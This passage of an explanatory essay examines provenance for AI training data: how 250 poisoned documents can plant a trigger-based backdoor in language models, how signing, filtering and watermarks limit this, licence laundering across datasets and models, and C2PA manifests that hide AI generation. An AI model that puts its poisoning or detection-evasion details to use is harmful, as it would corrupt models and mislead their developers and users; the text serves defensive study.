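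With partial coverage, a missing timestamp is weak evidence, just as a missing signature is, because most genuine old pages never had one.

### 250 poisoned documents and 100,000 unsigned ones

Partial coverage is more worrying when someone is trying to poison the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a few hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, so that a model would behave normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

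The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

This weakens a suggestion in the NSA's guidance, published five months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. Training on clean data *after* the poison may be more useful. In a separate test, this later training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

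If 250 documents are enough, even very high signing rates leave plenty of room for an attacker in a corpus of a billion documents:

| Share of documents signed | Unsigned documents | Multiple of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 million | 2,000,000 |
| 99% | 10 million | 40,000 |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 400 |
| 99.999975% | 250 | 1 |

The number 250 is not a universal threshold, because Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors and didn't check whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Graf and colleagues, who planted biased claims about companies, found that this later training removed more of the effect in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Both are very small by current standards. The attacker also has to get past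 the filters. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13 per cent, placing 250 documents through comments would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. That is feasible with automated posting and, unlike the timed Wikipedia edits, doesn't require knowing when anyone will take a copy.

A developer with 99.99 per cent coverage could delete the rest. Losing 100,000 documents out of a billion would hardly affect the model. If some of them are valuable, people could read them all in about 830 hours, at 30 seconds each.

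Automatic screening also works better on a small remainder. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It would catch 225 of the 250 poisoned documents among the 100,000 unsigned ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, which a few people could check in a day or two. The 25 it missed would be well below the 100 that proved too few in the experiment. The same detector would raise ten million false alarms if applied to the whole billion. Real detectors are less predictable. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters collections of images and captions, suppressed a wide range of attacks across 19 configurations, but attackers who adapt to it remain a problem, and it removes some data even from clean collections.

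A developer can also give unsigned text less weight. If the training program uses only one in ten unsigned documents, an attacker must plant about 2,500 to get 250 into training. Putting unsigned text early in training and signed text last might also help, given the German-switching result, but the experiment was too small to estimate how much.

All of these replies depend on most documents being signed. If publishers sign 1 per cent of the web, 990 million of the billion documents are unsigned. That is too many for the developer to read, and deleting them or using only a tenth of them would mean giving up most of the corpus. The NSA offers little help, since it finds that crawled pages have no original version to hash and advises organisations that can't vet such data not to use it.

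If nearly all pages were signed, an attacker would probably switch from unsigned pages to planting comments on signed ones, which would be easier. At 0.13 per cent, up to 1.3 million of a billion crawled pages would have room for a planted comment, 13 times the number of unsigned documents in the example. An attacker could also register a domain, obtain a certificate and sign poisoned pages directly.

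Signatures help once somebody finds a poisoned document. The developer can look up who signed it and exclude all of that signer's documents from the next model's training data. With unsigned text, the developer has at best a web address, and one attacker may have used hundreds of addresses.

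## Licence labels lost between datasets and models

Developers also train on ready-made datasets, especially when fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Many of these datasets come from Hugging Face, the dominant public site for sharing datasets and AI models, where uploaders can name a licence on the dataset's page. This label is about the simplest possible lineage tag, a word or two on what the owner allows. Nothing binds it to the data, so anyone can copy the files and upload them again under a different licence or none.

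Most licences belong to a few families. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Share-alike licences require anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same terms. Copyleft licences, common in software, are a stricter version. Non-commercial licences rule out business use. Some newer licences for AI models ban particular uses, such as surveillance.

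### The 2023 audit

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked the licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. Annotators looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the one shown on Hugging Face, GitHub and the research catalogue Papers with Code. Each site showed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets, but the annotators failed to find one for only 31 per cent. Many creators had therefore chosen a licence that the sites did not show.

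The sites' labels were too permissive for 29 per cent of datasets on GitHub, 27 per cent on Hugging Face and 16 per cent on Papers with Code. These figures include restricted datasets that a site showed without any licence. On Hugging Face, creators had limited 432 datasets to non-commercial or academic use, but the site listed 122 of these as open to commercial use, 217 with no licence and only 93 with a restriction. According to Mahari and colleagues, contributors often mistook the licence on a dataset's code for the licence on the data.

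Some of the errors depend on the annotators' decision to treat OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. The terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to build competing models, and they made up about 12 per cent of the licences the annotators recorded. The decision is debatable because the terms are a contract with OpenAI's customers and may not bind someone else who downloads a dataset built from that output.

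### Following licences into models and applications

A team at Queen's University in Canada has since published three audits that follow licences from datasets to models and on to applications. The researchers linked datasets to models using the lists of training datasets that some publishers include in a model's metadata. They linked models to applications by searching GitHub for Python files containing a model's name, then analysing the code to confirm that it loaded the model.

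The first audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, traced the most popular models into about 136,000 code repositories, and counted how often a licence conflicted with the one before it in the chain. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) assembled 124,278 chains, each linking one dataset, one model and one application, and checked whether copyright notices survived. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed families of licences along 232,270 chains.

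| Audit | Measure | Dataset to model | Model to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Links that conflict with the earlier licence | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| February 2026 | Links that keep an existing copyright notice | 27.6% (16 of 58) | 5.8% (121 of 2,104) |
| July 2026 | Links that keep the licence family | 65.4% | 86.4% |

The first audit found most conflicts at the application step, while the third found most losses at the model step. Differences between their samples probably explain much of this. The first audit's application step included popular models that don't list their training data, and many of these models have AI-specific licences. The third audit covered only models that list their datasets.

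The 35.5 per cent figure also depends heavily on the researchers' rules for what counts as a conflict. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover AI-specific licences, it falls to 3.2 per cent. About 85 per cent of the conflicts involved an AI-specific licence followed by a permissive one, and without those conflicts the rate would be 5.3 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues note that AI-specific licences commonly let an application use another licence for its own code if it also includes the model's terms. An application that only downloads the model at run time may have a weaker duty to include those terms than one that ships a copy.

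The July audit found that 62.3 per cent of chains passed through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. When the dataset declared no licence, the model had a definite one in 88.8 per cent of cases. Jewitt and colleagues call this licence laundering, and use the same term for replacing a licence with one from a different family. They hold that the owner keeps all rights when there is no licence, whereas Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat an unlicensed dataset as open to commercial use.

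In the 87,639 chains with a licence at every step, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time. Share-alike terms survived in 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7 per cent, and every other licence family with substantial obligations survived less than 7 per cent of the time. The high figure for permissive licences doesn't show that developers check dataset licences, because most applications on GitHub use a permissive licence anyway and would usually match by accident.

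The February audit supports this reading. Permissive licences require people to keep the notices, yet applications kept them in only 5.8 per cent of their links to models, even though the test covered only models that came with both the full licence text and a copyright notice. The test looked for the exact wording of each notice, so it would have missed rephrased credits. Only 2.3 per cent of permissively labelled datasets and 3.2 per cent of permissively labelled models included both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of applications. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the sites' designs encourage this difference, since GitHub users conventionally add a licence file and Hugging Face users fill in a label.

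Popular datasets dominate the chain figures because every combination of dataset, model and application counts separately. A text dataset taken from Wikipedia starts 4,849 chains, only 86 of which keep both of its licence families to the end. The most used tenth of unlicensed datasets accounts for 89.5 per cent of the cases where a model gained a licence that its dataset lacked. Clarifying the rights to a few datasets would therefore fix much of the problem, though this could be difficult for a collection like ImageNet, whose pictures have many owners.

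All three audits could follow a dataset's licence only into models that listed their training data. Of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, only 136,890 (7.1 per cent) did so in their metadata. The researchers also kept only models and applications with some sign of popularity. They don't know whether publishers who disclose their datasets handle licences better or worse than the rest.

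### One chain from dataset to application

The publisher of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that helps software compare the meanings of sentences, lists 21 training datasets. Three have share-alike terms and nine have no declared licence, but the model is labelled Apache-2.0, a permissive licence without the share-alike terms. The model's files also leave out the full Apache text, so applications can't pass it on.

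The July audit found 1,656 applications that use this model. Suppose one is a tool for searching company documents that its developer releases under the MIT licence. A lawyer at a company that wants to use the tool sees "MIT", looks up the model and sees "Apache-2.0". Both licences allow commercial use, so she approves the tool. She would have to look up all 21 datasets to discover the share-alike terms.

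Share-alike terms apply to adaptations, and Mahari and colleagues point out that the law hasn't settled whether a model is an adaptation of its training data. If it isn't, the model's Apache label may be proper. The audits therefore measure lost licence information rather than proven breaches.

There is less doubt when the restriction applies to the model itself. Upstage's language model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has a non-commercial licence. The application ai-gradio uses this model but declares no licence, so a business that adopts ai-gradio gets no warning about the restriction.

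### What a signed licence would change

Suppose the creators of one of the share-alike datasets had built a Merkle tree over its files, then signed and timestamped the root together with the licence. Someone else could still upload the same files under an MIT label, but couldn't alter the original notice. Anyone who rebuilt the tree and looked up the root would find that earlier notice. If Hugging Face also required uploaders to sign their labels, the new label would identify the account or organisation that had changed the terms.

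A timestamp would also help when creators change a licence. Mahari and colleagues mention MPT-StoryTeller, a model whose publisher revised its licence after release. Someone who had kept a signed and timestamped copy of the original licence could show what its terms were before the change.

But most of the losses in the audits look like omissions rather than forgery. The researchers could usually read the original licence on a public page, but the next publisher hadn't carried it forward. A signature can't make a publisher copy a notice or list its datasets, and it can't supply a licence that the creators never chose. Converting the files to another format would also change the root, so a lookup would fail.

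An automatic warning would probably prevent more of these losses. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to show the earlier licences beside the current one and flag conflicts. In the first audit, their prototype checker found at least one compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts at the application step, so developers could have avoided most of them by choosing a different licence. Signed licences would make such a checker more reliable because it could use the creators' own statement instead of a later uploader's entry.

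A signer can still attach the wrong licence. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, circulated under an MIT label. If its uploader had signed the files and the label, the signature would have verified, although the uploader had no right to license the books. Denmark's Rights Alliance forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use, an exception to US copyright, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The ruling depended on where the copies came from, and an MIT label would not have changed their source. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

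Ownership can be complicated even when everyone is honest. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, contains paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about them. The dataset's creators may own the questions, but Wikipedia's contributors wrote the paragraphs. A single signed licence for the whole dataset would hide this distinction unless the signer listed the rights to each part.

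### The case for one shared framework

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2023 audit, argued in 2024 that tools for authenticity, consent and provenance fail partly because people develop them separately. Signed media can show where a picture came from but contains little information about privacy or licensing, and C2PA has since moved its AI-training assertion out of its standard. Signing also mostly applies to single files, while developers tend to work with compilations. A consent register can record that an artist refuses training, but each AI company needs its own code to apply it. Dataset documentation covers much more, but people may fill it in badly or not at all.

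They don't propose another standard. They want existing ones to work together in a framework with five properties:

- It covers every kind of data and source.
- People can verify the information or judge how reliable it is.
- Software can search the records and combine them.
- Users can add new kinds of information as laws and needs change.
- Each dataset points to its sources, even after repackaging.

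The later audits support the case for searchable records and links to sources. With both, software could have traced all-MiniLM-L6-v2 back to its 21 datasets and shown the lawyer the share-alike terms. The framework also requires verification, but Longpre and colleagues expect errors and suggest handling them with edit histories, as Wikipedia does, or with confirmations from the data's creators. A digital signature would suit such a confirmation, but the framework could also work without one.

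Cost is a serious obstacle. The 2023 audit needed legal experts and many hours of annotation for 1,858 datasets, and by April 2025 Hugging Face hosted almost 200 times as many datasets. Another obstacle is that companies become easier to sue when they reveal their sources. Longpre and colleagues suggest public funding and legal protection for companies that disclose, and they warn that a burdensome framework would favour large developers. Without such protection or a disclosure law, a company with doubtful sources seems to have little reason to take part.

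### US law on removing rights information

Section 1202 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", which includes an author's name, a copyright notice and licence terms. It also forbids distributing works while knowing that someone has removed this information without authority. The law firm Venable (2024) explains that the defendant must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that their actions would help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement.

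Courts have disagreed about whether the law covers copies that aren't identical to the original. If it covers only identical copies, and a coding tool reproduces a programmer's function without the copyright notice, changing two variable names is enough to defeat the programmer's claim.

Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public GitHub code, alleging that it sometimes reproduced their code without the accompanying notices. According to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024), the trial judge held that the law requires an identical copy and noted that the programmers had acknowledged Copilot's output was more often a modified version.

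Publishers' groups, including the News/Media Alliance, asked the appeals court to reject that rule. STM, which represents academic publishers, argued that it conflicts with the law's wording and with international treaties, and that text is especially easy to alter. The technology industry group CCIA took the other side, fearing that any AI output resembling existing code could lead to a claim. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, likewise describes the suit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision.

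On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). The judges concluded that Copilot creates new works that never contained the programmers' notices, so it doesn't remove anything from an existing copy. The ruling focuses on removal rather than on whether two texts match exactly. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal, so changing a few words is not guaranteed to avoid liability.

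The ruling also weakens a broader view of the law. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), published six months earlier, describes section 1202 as requiring people who copy a work to copy its rights information too. After the ruling, creators in California and the other western states that the Ninth Circuit covers can't rely on a missing notice alone.

For training data, the more important question is whether developers break the law when they strip notices while preparing a corpus. The programmers tried to raise this "input" theory on appeal, but the court held that they had forfeited it and left the question undecided, though other cases may settle it. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit alleging that Meta had removed rights information from art used for training, but let the artist try again. Anthropic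 cited the Copilot ruling a day after it appeared, to defend against a similar claim by music publishers. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that the court in that case set a hearing on both sides' motions for 21 October.

Signed licences could give creators better evidence in such cases. A timestamped signature covering both a work and its licence notice would show that the notice was attached to the work on a certain date. It wouldn't show who removed the notice, because another website might have dropped it before the developer's crawler arrived. The creator would still have to prove what the developer did and knew.

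A contract avoids some of these difficulties. The programmers' two breach-of-contract claims were not part of the appeal, and Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or restrict access to their data. A creator who gives files only to people who have accepted the terms at least knows who received them.

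## AI-generated images signed as human edits

Anyone who checks can see that a licence is missing, but an omission from a signed manifest is harder to notice because the signature still verifies and the remaining entries look like a complete history.

Suppose a stock library offers an AI-generated picture of a flooded street. Whoever signed its C2PA manifest listed a single edit in a photo editor and left out the AI generation. A dataset builder who treats every image with valid credentials as human-made will accept it.

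In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced 500 AI-generated images signed as human edits, each with a hidden watermark identifying it as AI-generated. A manifest check passed every image as a human edit, while a watermark check flagged every one as synthetic. They call such an image an "authenticated fake".

### What the signer leaves out

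The attacker in their threat model can generate images and get them signed, but can't forge a signature, compromise a certification authority or break cryptography. The attack requires none of these, because the fake's signature is genuine and nobody has altered the signed statements. Validators check the signed metadata and watermark detectors check the pixels, but neither uses the other's result.

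Under C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest must record whether the file was newly created or opened for editing, and a newly created picture needs a source type, a standard label for how it was made. An image generator that signs its own output and follows the rules therefore has to declare that the picture came from an AI model. Nemecek and colleagues write that the C2PA specification doesn't require signers to declare this, which is a little too broad.

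The gap appears at the next step, when someone opens a picture that has lost its manifest or never had one. The editing program often can't tell whether the picture came from a generator. Even when it can, C2PA's labelling advice, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026), makes it optional to label the picture as AI-made.

The same document has a source type called "humanEdits", and one of its examples applies this label to a person's changes to an AI-generated picture. This is honest because the earlier manifest, which the program keeps as an ingredient, should record that a model generated the picture. But a dataset builder who reads only the latest entry will see only human edits. If a social network had already stripped the earlier manifest, the file would not declare any use of AI, even though nobody had lied.

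The July document gives honest signers ways to distinguish a fully generated picture from a photograph with AI-generated parts, name the model, and mark the exact area it changed. This is advice, and the binding rules are still those in the specification. Nemecek and colleagues had suggested requiring signing programs to check for an existing watermark before issuing a manifest, but the document doesn't mention watermarks.

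That change would mostly help with careless laundering. A signing program would need a detector for every watermark in use, which would be hard to support in a camera or a small editing app. A dishonest signer could also use software that skips the check.

### The four combinations

A picture either has a valid manifest or doesn't, and a detector either finds an AI watermark in it or doesn't. Nemecek and colleagues named the four combinations and split the last one according to whether the manifest declares AI:

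| Valid manifest | AI watermark found | Name in the paper | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone | 500 |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance | 500 |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content | None |
| Yes, and it declares AI | Yes | Verified synthetic | 500 |
| Yes, but it doesn't declare AI | Yes | Authenticated fake | 2,000 |

Only the last row contains a contradiction. The third row, which the experiment didn't include, matters most to a dataset builder because genuine signed photographs belong there.

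### The experiment

The researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model from Stability AI, using prompts on a wide range of subjects. They turned off the model's own watermark and added Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in the pixels. A detector reads 256 bits from a picture, and the researchers counted the watermark as present if more than 192 of them (75 per cent) matched the bits they had embedded.

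Unmarked pictures should match about half the bits by chance, and they averaged 50.2 per cent. Marked pictures averaged 99.9 per cent, and the lowest score was 97.3 per cent. If the bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses, as the reported scores suggest, fewer than one in a trillion of these pictures would pass 192 matching bits by chance. False alarms would then be negligible even in a collection of billions of pictures.

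The team also applied JPEG compression, a slight crop and a simulated screenshot to each watermarked image before signing it. The lowest scores were 97.3, 90.2 and 90.6 per cent respectively, all far above the threshold. This brought the total to 3,500 test images, and a check that combined the manifest with the watermark assigned every one to the correct row of the table.

They also uploaded one of the pictures to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for reading manifests. The site displayed the picture as AI-generated when it had an honest manifest, but as a human edit, with no mention of AI, when it had the misleading one. In both cases the only warning was that the site didn't recognise the certificate's issuer.

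### How far the perfect score reaches

The score mainly measures how robust Pixel Seal is. The combined check applies the definitions in the table, so it can fail only if the manifest check or the watermark detector fails, and the detector never came close to failing. The 2,000 authenticated fakes were four versions each of 500 pictures. With no misses among 500 pictures, the true miss rate for this generator and watermark could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent.

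For the 500 unmarked pictures, "classified correctly" means only that the check correctly reported neither a manifest nor a watermark. A model generated all 500, but the check had no way of recognising them as AI-generated. The experiment included no camera photographs, so it can't show how well the check separates human work from machine work.

The researchers knew which watermark to look for and which 256 bits it contained, but a dataset builder may know neither. *AI Watermarking* (2026) notes that Google and Meta have released papers and code for their watermarking schemes, but that it isn't clear how closely these match what the companies deploy.

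The researchers also simplified the experiment by issuing their own certificates instead of getting them from a recognised authority. A builder who accepted only signers on C2PA's Trust List would therefore have rejected every signed picture in the experiment, whether or not its claims were true. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from a recognised product would remove the warning but not the contradiction. They are probably right, given that a tester had already got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, but they didn't test a commercial editor.

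The paper also didn't test attempts to remove the watermark. It cites a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, and says that removal "leaves an observable absence". I don't find this reassuring, because a camera photograph doesn't have an AI watermark either. A fake without its watermark would fall in the "authenticated content" row and look exactly like the genuine photographs there. The paper acknowledges a similar problem in its limitations, calling a watermark too weak to survive processing arguably more dangerous than the contradiction itself.

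### How many generators mark their images

A joint check can only catch pictures from generators that add a watermark. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators and found some machine-readable mark in the output of 19. Marking was most common among companies that ran their own models, at eight out of ten. Only two of the ten systems hosted on Hugging Face marked their pictures, and Stable Diffusion XL, which Nemecek and colleagues used in their experiment, was not one of them.

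Five of the 50 generators in this audit, or 10 per cent, used C2PA. Nemecek and colleagues quote the audit as finding C2PA-style labels in 18 per cent, but that is the share with visible marks, such as a logo in the corner. Eight generators had an invisible watermark, but for five of those the auditors found it in only some of the pictures.

The newest audit is the one from September 2026 in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files to social networks. Before uploading them, the team recorded which marks each of the ten tools had added:

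| Mark | All 50 generators, 2025 | The ten companies running their own models, 2025 | Ten popular tools, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any machine-readable mark | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| C2PA manifest | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Invisible watermark | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Signed manifests appear to have spread faster than watermarks, judging by the last two columns, which are the fairest comparison even though their lists of tools differ. This doesn't help a joint check, because platforms strip manifests. Only Gemini and the OpenAI and Runway tools had a detectable watermark, and all three used Google's SynthID. Luma added only a visible mark. Meta AI added metadata but no verifiable C2PA manifest, although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee, as Indicator had pointed out in the spring.

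These counts probably miss some watermarks, because auditors can find only those they have detectors for. Meta has said that it adds an invisible watermark, but it had not released a detector when the 2025 audit appeared. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, discovered another by reverse-engineering the software. Microsoft's server sends Paint and Photos an identifier, which they hide in the pixels of images generated on the user's computer. Dataset builders can't use such a watermark unless they know it exists and can read it.

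A count of tools also understates how many pictures have a watermark, because a few companies produce so many of the pictures. Google says more than 180 billion pieces of content carry SynthID (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). It opened its detector to the public in October.

### Access to detectors

When Nemecek and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no deployed system that compared the two kinds of evidence. Soon afterwards, OpenAI previewed a partial one, a public tool that checks an uploaded picture for both Content Credentials and SynthID. It covers only OpenAI's own products, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out.

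Other companies are further behind. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 providers of generative AI, after laws requiring them took effect in California and the European Union. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every test image from its own generator. These results are probably a better guide to what a dataset builder should expect than Pixel Seal's perfect score.

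Checking by hand is also impractical for a corpus. IPTC describes fact-checkers uploading pictures to each provider's system one at a time. Under the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, signatories can meet their commitment with an open specification, downloadable software or a free API. A builder with a billion images would much prefer software it could run locally, since sending every picture to several companies would be slow and reveal the contents of the corpus.

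### What a dataset builder can catch

Suppose a dataset builder has collected 100,000 pictures with valid manifests that don't mention AI, 10,000 of which are AI-generated. If 30 per cent of the AI-generated pictures have a watermark the builder can detect, checking watermarks against manifests removes 3,000 pictures, and the AI-generated share falls from 10 per cent to 7.2 per cent. If 90 per cent have one, the share falls to 1.1 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on how many of the AI-generated pictures have a readable watermark, and hardly at all on the logic that compares it with the manifest.

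The check should work best against carelessness. If someone makes a picture with Gemini, downloads it from a platform that has stripped its manifest, and retouches it in a program that signs the result, the SynthID watermark will usually still be in the pixels. But someone who wants to pass off AI images as photographs can choose a generator that adds no watermark, or run an open model and turn the watermark off, as the researchers did. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake detectors, describes software that judges the image itself as the only recourse for unmarked pictures. Such software could supplement a joint check, but it would only estimate whether a picture was AI-generated.

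A joint check can also reject genuine photographs. Nemecek and colleagues mention attacks that copy a watermark from one picture to another, so someone could mark a real photograph of the flood as synthetic. An AI tool used to remove a lamp post might also leave a watermark on a photograph that is otherwise accurate. Losing a few such photographs does little harm to a large corpus, but the builder shouldn't publish the rejected pictures as a list of fakes.

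Even without a watermark detector, the builder should read the whole chain of manifests, not only the latest one, because an AI declaration may appear in an ingredient. An image whose manifest doesn't mention AI should count as human-made only if the chain leads back to a camera's "created" entry, signed with the camera maker's certificate. The misleading manifests in the experiment would fail this test because they contain only an edit. To pass it, an attacker would have to get a camera to sign a false record, which is harder than omitting information.

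But the stricter rule would leave the builder with very few images, because only 0.22 per cent of the news images in IPTC's July crawl had any manifest.

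## AI-generated text in another model's training data

Text is harder to label than pictures because people rarely pass it on as a file. Suppose someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum. Even if the chatbot delivered the answer as a signed document, the signature would be in the document's metadata, and copying the text would leave it behind. The provider could keep a signed hash of every answer, but adding one comma would change the hash, and whoever crawled the forum page would have no reason to look for a match.

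Some providers watermark their models' text by adding a statistical pattern to the word choices, which survives copying and pasting. A watermark is weaker evidence than a signature because it gives only a probability that a certain model was involved. It is also harder to check, because the detector needs the provider's secret key, whereas anyone can verify a signature with a public key. Whoever holds the secret key could also use it to produce marked text.

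### A secret list of favoured words

The watermarking scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 is probably the easiest to follow. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* To choose each token, a language model first scores every token in its vocabulary. Before the model chooses, the watermarking program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a small bonus to every green token's score. The lists change from one position to the next, so the text doesn't favour the same words throughout.

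A detector with the key rebuilds each list and counts the green tokens. Text from another source should contain them about as often as chance predicts, and the detector measures the excess:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green tokens, and p is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Without a watermark, the expected number of green tokens is pT. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how far g typically falls from pT by chance, so z is how many standard deviations g is above pT.

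If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked forum post of 200 tokens (about 150 words) would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, the z-score is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2, which only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would reach. If someone rewrites enough of the post to halve the excess, the count drops to 115 and the z-score to about 2.1, which about one unmarked text in 60 would reach.

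In a corpus of a billion unmarked documents of this length, a threshold of 4.2 would produce about 11,000 false alarms, and a threshold of 2.1 about 17 million. Longer texts are easier to judge because the excess grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. An 800-token post with the weaker pattern would again score about 4.2.

The problem grows with the number of providers because each has its own key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that run the same open model and each mark its output with a different key. A developer would have to test every document 100 times. At the 4.2 threshold, this would raise false alarms from 11,000 to about 1.1 million. A higher threshold would reduce them but miss more short watermarked texts.

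### Watermarks that keep the model's own odds

The bonus for green tokens changes how often the model uses each word, which can make its writing worse. Newer schemes avoid this by changing only the source of randomness. They are based on a proposal Scott Aaronson made in 2022, while he was at OpenAI. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds on that proposal and sets out the mathematics.

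Suppose the model is completing "The weather was cold and", and gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. The program uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each word, say 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey". It raises each number to the power of 1 divided by the word's probability and picks the word with the higher result, which here is "grey", with 0.57 against 0.32 for "overcast". Over many different contexts, the program still picks "overcast" 60 per cent of the time.

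The detector recovers the number R behind each chosen token and adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text. For "grey", R is 0.8, so it contributes 1.6. Tokens in unmarked text contribute 1 on average, so a total well above the number of tokens points to the watermark.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, reaches a similar result by choosing each word through a knockout tournament. The program draws candidate words from the model's probabilities, and the candidate with the higher key-dependent score wins each round.

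Both methods work only where more than one word would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only correct continuation is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect the word choice. Factual passages and computer code offer fewer choices than essays and therefore contain weaker marks.

Sander and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested their scheme, TextSeal, on 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers in five languages. Human judges had no majority preference in 79 per cent of the pairs. In the rest, they preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times. At a threshold that would wrongly flag one unmarked text in 1,000, the detector recognised 63.3 per cent of the marked answers, which averaged only about 150 tokens. A corpus builder who used that threshold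 on a billion human documents would get about a million false alarms.

Web pages also mix sources, so averaging scores across a page can hide a marked paragraph. In another test, the team placed 400 marked tokens inside unmarked Wikipedia text. A detector that scored the whole document lost the signal once the document passed about 4,000 tokens, while one that searched for suspicious stretches still found it at 12,000.

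### How a student model inherits a watermark

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is an efficient form of laundering because the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability from training files that contain only plain text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta restrict it in their terms of service. A signature on the teacher's answers would not survive in the student, because the student's weights contain no copy of the signed bytes.

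A watermark can pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its text. In the weather example, the key always gives "grey" the higher number after the same few tokens. If the training data contains many answers with those tokens, "grey" follows them more often than the teacher's true odds would produce, and the student learns that preference. The student's own text then slightly favours the same words as the teacher's key, so the key's owner can test that text for the pattern.

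Researchers call such watermarks radioactive. A 2024 paper by Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues established the effect for language models. Pan and colleagues write that earlier research on inherited watermarks reported p-values below 10⁻³⁰, even when the tester could not see inside the teacher and used prompts unrelated to the student's training data. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no watermark. Later experiments showed that this figure depends heavily on the watermark's design and on what the tester has access to.

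Pan and colleagues used GLM-4-9b-chat as the teacher and had it write 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. They trained two students on these, Llama-7b and the smaller Llama-3.2-1b, with either the green-list watermark or SynthID-Text. They then prompted the students with unrelated web text and scored what they wrote. For Llama-7b, the median p-values over samples of a million tokens were:

| Preceding tokens that set the favoured words | Green-list watermark | SynthID-Text |
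|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
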